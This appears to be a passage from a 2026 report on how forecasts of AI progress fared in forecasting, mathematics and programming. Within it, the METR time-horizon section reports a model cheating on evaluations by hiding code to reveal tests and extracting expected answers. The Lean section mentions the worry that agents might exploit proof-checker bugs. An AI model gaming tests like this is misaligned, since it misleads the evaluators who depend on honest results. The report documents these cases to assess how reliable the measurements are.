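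Even this group underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and a forecaster who expected that to triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion.

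The respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Overall, they were better at predicting test scores than the consequences of those scores.

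An analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, published in July 2021 and cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster progress than occurred. The large underestimates on language benchmarks came later.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, though in his view only slightly. Most things they had said would happen within six months took between six and 18 months.

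His examples go beyond test scores. Most LEAP panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The *AI 2027* scenario projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, however, events had moved at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

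Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published rough figures for where current trends would lead by the end of 2026. About three were on track, and three or four were too low. In August 2025 he joined LEAP and made formal forecasts with ranges. Of the five he reviewed, three results fell within his range, and his forecasts for the other two, FrontierMath and a programming test, were far too low. He predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too optimistic. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

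His verdict on company leaders is the least secure part of the scorecard because it relies on a rule of thumb rather than recorded medians, which the other groups have. A stricter judge could reach a harsher verdict from the same delays. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger marks well-known predictions as either hits or misses in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026, its misses included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

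The two scorings are compatible because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the website but as a small error for Todd. A year's delay matters less to someone planning several years ahead than to someone deciding what to buy next month. The site also collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

### When machines would match the best forecasters

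People have tried to use AI for forecasting itself, and forecasters disagreed about how soon it would succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that, on a podcast that year, the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said it would take one or two.

The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems' forecasts of events that have not yet happened. Earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A model may have seen those answers in its training data.

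In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters, unusually, expected the fastest progress, but many of them thought an early win would prove little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that a system would eventually beat the human score by chance, because new ones enter every two weeks.

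Parity probably came sooner than any of those dates. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gathers forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

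ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. It uses software to generate "dataset questions" from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and it takes "market questions" from prediction platforms. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

The accuracy of Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The data therefore give no reason to think either is better, though a modest difference is still possible.

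### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. In *Not So Fast*, it mainly objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone in that exercise and hardly updated their answers, although research shows that teams forecast better. The institute compares them with today's systems by adjusting for question difficulty, and it accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment said that its clients usually get at least 16 superforecasters on a question, while the exercise averaged about eight.

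Good Judgment also doubts that the systems forecast independently. On market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good prediction. The answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system did as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, compared with the market's low 90s. The cut happened, but their Brier score on that question was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

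The superforecasters had also seen the market prices in 2024, so access to prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system caught up with these forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

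His figures use a 100-point scale based on the Brier score, on which someone who always says 50% gets 50. A forecaster who repeated the market price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's simple test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

Metaculus avoids the outdated comparison by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Ten of its professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best AI entrants, which it calls bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gave the scores for every season. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

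| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. The trend in the first four scores had suggested that the bots would fall further behind. The best individual professionals are still ahead. Metaculus reported that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring on the 99 questions that both sides answered. In summer, four of the ten did. These questions usually settle within a few months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for later decades.

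Two comparisons with different weaknesses therefore suggest that the best AI systems had roughly caught up with top forecasters on short-range questions by mid-2026. That fits Cowen's forecast of one or two years and is much earlier than Silver's. Some sceptics have changed their minds. In August 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company. At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup.

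### What machine forecasters may be used for

The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is cost. A team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), and prediction markets cover few of the questions a particular organisation cares about. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model guided through a long research process by other software, so anyone can ask it about almost anything. Traders were among the first users. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a company founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence, since people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell them.

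Governments might want conditional forecasts, such as how many people would die of a disease if vaccination were compulsory rather than voluntary. Alexander reports that several companies already offer them. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

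Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a government what its policy would cause. For example, voters might turn to the opposition because the economy is weak, and the economy might stay weak whoever wins. A forecast linking an opposition victory to a bad economy would be correct, but no reason to vote against the opposition. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare what happens, which nobody can do with a real election.

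Good Judgment uses AI more modestly, for tasks from drafting questions to writing reports, but keeps people involved in all its client work. In April 2026, it reported that AI in its trials had written questions that were ambiguous or assumed data that did not exist.

AI forecasters have so far been no better than people at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving, by the end of the year, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one that September, though formal validation could take several years.

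## Mathematics

AI has beaten some forecasts in mathematics by decades. The forecasts cover a school contest, a benchmark of research-level exercises, and the field's most famous unsolved problems, and AI succeeded at each level between July 2025 and November 2026. Progress in mathematics is unusually easy to date because a proof is either right or wrong, and software can often check it.

### Olympiad gold

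In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Three years earlier, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk who disagree about how abruptly AI will improve, had a public bet on the same question. In the terms Christiano posted in February 2022, he gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky won, though he had not committed to gold being likely either. The outcome favours his forecast over Christiano's by about two to one, which is weak evidence for his wider views. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4%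 chance of solving the hardest problem and, as he expected, both systems failed on the sixth problem in 2025.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. Each has a definite answer that software can check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

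Todd's forecast for LEAP was 32% for the end of 2026. That was higher than most, but AI passed it a year early. He had not known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one.

The AI Digest's respondents predicted the score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. The best score was only 2% when their survey opened, according to Epoch AI, but many of them had the advantage of seeing o3's result before they answered.

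### Forecasts for a Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Several groups have forecast when AI would solve another, but their questions differed. LEAP (2025) asked when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result.

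| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents | December 2024 | Solve a problem of this kind | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | Solve one or substantially assist | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | June 2026 | Solve one independently, with journal publication | 50% by December 2035 |

ESPAI asks only whether a leading lab could do a task, so its respondents didn't need to allow time for journals or prize committees. Their date is still more than a decade later than the other two. They answered before AI won Olympiad gold, which may explain part of the difference.

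LEAP also counts solutions reached with substantial AI assistance, but it is stricter about what counts as solved. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to write the LEAP paper, told the Forecasting Research Institute that assistance is substantial if five specialists would agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Institute must also recognise the solution, which it does only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2% by 2027, but at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

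LEAP's experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. Much of the argument was about whether a Millennium problem is a larger Olympiad problem or a different sort of task. The optimists pointed to the gold medals and to the ease of checking mathematics. The pessimists answered that known techniques solve a contest problem in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and probably needs new concepts. One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI's novel results so far "would be very easy for top working mathematicians."

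On Metaculus the median moved later as AI improved. It was December 2033 in January 2025, and after the Olympiad result Metaculus users had it at August 2035. Only 14 to 18 people had forecast on that question, so a few newcomers could have caused the change. A larger group of 230 gave a 38% chance in November 2025 on a question that the Metaculus user isinlor posted in 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

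### The proofs of 2026

In February, a test of AI's mathematical ability encouraged doubters. Eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, minor theorems of the kind they might give a talented graduate student, and challenged AI to prove them within about a week. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own trials, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI, whose models had help from human experts, thought six of its ten answers were probably right.

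Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had expected two or three correct proofs from public models. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, he predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem on its own within ten years. He gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis in that time. He based his doubts on close use of the models, which he found could apply known techniques but had not invented any. They were weakest in his own areas, algebraic geometry and number theory. They couldn't carry out a project that would take a person six months, and their ideas for deep open problems were "almost always nonsense." He added that he would not be surprised to see good mathematical research follow if models began to manage six-month software projects.

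In May OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 as a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A week later human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July AI had made highly significant contributions. It adds that even the best of them applied known techniques, and that developing new theory would be a significant further step.

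The remaining Millennium problems were still "as far out of reach for AI as they are for humans", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, published in August. This was a reasonable judgement, since AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's list of open problems, and OpenAI's new model Astra had failed on the Millennium problems. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought more computing power might change that.

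Weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. The solution shows that a smooth flow under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the blowup, running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

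Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out how to approach the problem using a term for outside forces that most experts leave out of the equations. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then used that approach with Anthropic's models to prove blowup for the simpler equations of a frictionless fluid. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their work and that its researchers finished it with a single prompt, as Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. OpenAI denied the allegation. Either way, the human groundwork fits Epoch AI's description of AI extending known techniques, though those techniques went much further than the doubters had expected.

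*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Later that month OpenAI released a proof of half of another Millennium problem, showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half, about the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

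Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after working with Anthropic's model Claude for months. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. By Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, one of the areas where Litt had found the models weakest.

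### How the forecasts score

AI reached the Millennium milestone about 28 years before ESPAI's date. But under LEAP's rules, neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the Riemann proof can count before late 2028, so the experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will be recorded as sensible. Some of them chose low numbers because of this delay. Their forecast for 2040 is a better guide to what they thought AI could do, because the rules leave ample time by then. The median expert still saw a 40% chance of failure.

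Metaculus's question could stay open for longer. Alpöge steered Claude, so AI did not produce the Riemann proof independently. OpenAI's agents have a better claim to independence, despite the human groundwork, but a journal would still have to publish their proof before the question could resolve.

Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. LEAP's pessimists and Litt reasoned similarly. The gap was narrower than they thought, at least for problems where people had already found a promising approach.

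A few people came closer. Hassabis was only a few months out on the timing, although a rival company got there first. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI could be a reliable coauthor by 2026, which The Decoder judges accurate. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Such successes are easy to find afterwards, and they are weaker evidence about forecasters in general than the survey medians are.

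### Why checkable answers speed progress

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. To train one, a company has it attempt the same problem many times, marks the answers with software, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Mathematics suits this method because software can mark millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. Legal arguments and novels are much harder to mark at that scale. Litt told Epoch AI that reasoning models, unlike earlier ones, apply well-known techniques with high reliability.

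The same ability to check answers lets a company profit from running many attempts at once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the figures are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

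Real attempts are not fully independent. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and Litt noted that even different companies' models tend to solve the same problems. Extra attempts also help little unless someone can identify the correct one. In the February test, the models expressed as much confidence in their eight wrong proofs as in the two right ones, and experts had to read all ten.

Marking only final answers also has limits, because a correct number can come from a faulty argument and an unsolved problem has no answer key. A proof checker removes both difficulties. In Lean, the checker most widely used in this work, an author writes definitions, theorems and every step of a proof as code. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A model can submit a proof, learn which step failed and try again without waiting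 for a person.

Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions that people still have to settle: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. Volunteers answered all four within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that the five main theorems depend only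 on Lean's three standard axioms.

One of those checkers was new. AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner responded by building a checker that is itself formally verified, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had not yet seen an agent try this unless asked to.

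Lean checks only the code, so the written proof in an AI-written paper may differ from the Lean proof that comes with it. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The written proof can therefore be wrong even when the theorem is true.

### What may come next

Routine proof search is already changing how some mathematicians work. The Decoder quotes a post by Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who says the best models match "a solid and indefatigable PhD student" in his area. He used one to do in a day what would once have taken weeks. Litt expects large gains from quick searches for interesting examples, because a mathematician can then test an idle idea without spending several days on it. He thought it very likely that automated systems would have advantages over people in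 many areas of mathematics within 15 to 20 years. He said that before the proofs of Navier–Stokes and Riemann, so 15 to 20 years now looks too long.

Checking the existing literature is a natural next use for AI. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil with problems that AI models had helped them find. Journals need such help because, according to Litt, mathematicians already write far more papers than referees can read carefully. Translating old papers into Lean would give firmer assurance than a model's opinion, but someone would still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original.

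In physics and engineering, proofs will probably matter less than other uses of AI. LEAP's experts expected that by 2030 a quarter of physics papers and 30% of materials science papers would mention AI methods in their abstracts, up from about 3% in 2022. Most of that AI use would be simulation and data analysis. Some panellists doubted that theoretical physics would change much by 2030, but they formed that view before the Yang–Mills proof. Engineers could use proof checkers more directly, to prove that a program or chip design meets its specification, as Breitner did with his own checker.

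Understanding the results will take longer than producing them. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Tao warns of an overload of proofs but sees a lasting role for mathematicians in deciding which results matter and how to explain them. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, is less hopeful. In 2000 he predicted a short golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of the work, before they transformed research altogether. He now fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously without any human community truly understanding it.

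It is less certain that people will keep choosing the questions. In early 2026, Litt said he had not seen new definitions, conjectures or research taste from AI. He was judging from the models' record up to then, which had also led him to expect no proofs of Millennium Prize Problems for a decade.

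## Programming

Software can check much of a programmer's work by testing the program, so programming shares the advantage that helped AI in mathematics. AI researchers again gave dates that were too late. The median forecast in the 2016 ESPAI was that AI would write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2026. OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, could do so in 2021. The 2022 panel still placed the task in the future.

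Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 panel also gave AI at least a 50% chance of managing a bigger job by 2028, coding an entire payment-processing site from scratch. Nobody seems to have recorded when AI first did this. By July 2026, one engineer supervising an AI model had translated a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days. He had an existing program to copy, unlike someone building a new site, but a payment site is also far smaller. AI almost certainly reached the milestone at least 18 months before the panel's date.

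### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming contest problems. It is continually updated with new problems, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. In the first published results, from 2025, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

In November and December 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, which now looks more sensible than the experts' median.

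GPT-5.2's 33% is five problems out of 15, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. With 15 problems, a 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts had forecast the equivalent of two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030.

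Todd gives a higher figure for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025, but does not name the set of problems. He may have used a different quarter's hard problems, since 8 out of 15 is 53%, or mistakenly used a score for medium problems, on which the best model in the first results also got 53%. He at least meant to compare scores on the hard problems, because his own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 would make no sense for medium ones. The 33% is safer to quote because its problem set is known. On either figure, AI had reached the experts' 2030 level about five years early.

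Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misjudging how scores grow when they are low. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as closer to a rise from 10% to 12%. Anyone who makes this mistake will underestimate future progress on a benchmark where the best models have only just begun to score.

### How METR measures time horizons

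METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It chose this measure because AI agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps (METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

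P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If k is 1 and the 50% horizon is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours and the 99% horizon is about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

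A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, when they can do them at all. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task may be quite different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

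The human times also come from people new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who already knew the code.

### Forecasts of the eight-hour task

In April and May 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public three, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

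The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which is about 10 months at one doubling every four months, or about 17 months at one every seven. METR had already measured a rise by the same factor in the 50% horizon, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

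Most panellists expected it to take far longer.

| Group | Median date for eight hours | Doubling time this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 13 months |
| Experts | 2030 | 23 months |
| Public | 2037 | 58 months |

The implied doubling times are calculated from the start of the survey to the end of each year. None is close to any doubling time METR has observed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which measures the 50% horizon, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

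The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. Reaching eight hours only by the end of 2030 would then require a doubling time of more than three years. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but more likely, many gave a sensible answer to the short-range question and a round, distant-sounding year for the long-range one, as respondents to ESPAI seem to have done.

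Forecasters who followed the trend more closely did better. Todd predicted an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he thought this was on track. In January, when the best model's 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by December, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours just weeks later, and that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

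METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons. If this one is too, and a week means 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be 10 hours with k at 1 and about five and a half hours with k at 0.7. AI has therefore either already passed the eight-hour milestone or is probably within a few months of it, about four years ahead of the experts' median forecast.

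### How far to trust the long horizons

METR has serious doubts about its own figures for long tasks. Early in 2026 its test set had 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

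When a model succeeds at almost every task, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' less.

Cheating caused a larger problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating attempts.

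| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

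The speed of progress is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Such an error would raise or lower every model's horizon together, so it would shift the trend line without changing its slope.

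Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and early 2025. That probably made progress over those two years look faster than it was. It can't explain the rise from one hour to five during 2025, because difficulty does increase steadily with length in that range.

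For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work that software can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80% horizon on real research work was only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

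### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts about programming expected too much of AI. The best known was about how much AI would be used. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. When the first deadline passed that September, the share across the industry was far below 90%. Google had put its own share at "well over 30%" in April, counting code in which engineers accepted AI's suggestions. In October Amodei made the much narrower claim that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

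The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. An engineer may spend a day deciding what a program should do, let AI write all of it in ten minutes, and spend another day finding what is wrong with it. AI would have written 100% of the code but saved the engineer perhaps a few hours.

METR directly measured the time saved in a trial published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

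| Who estimated | Change in time taken with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

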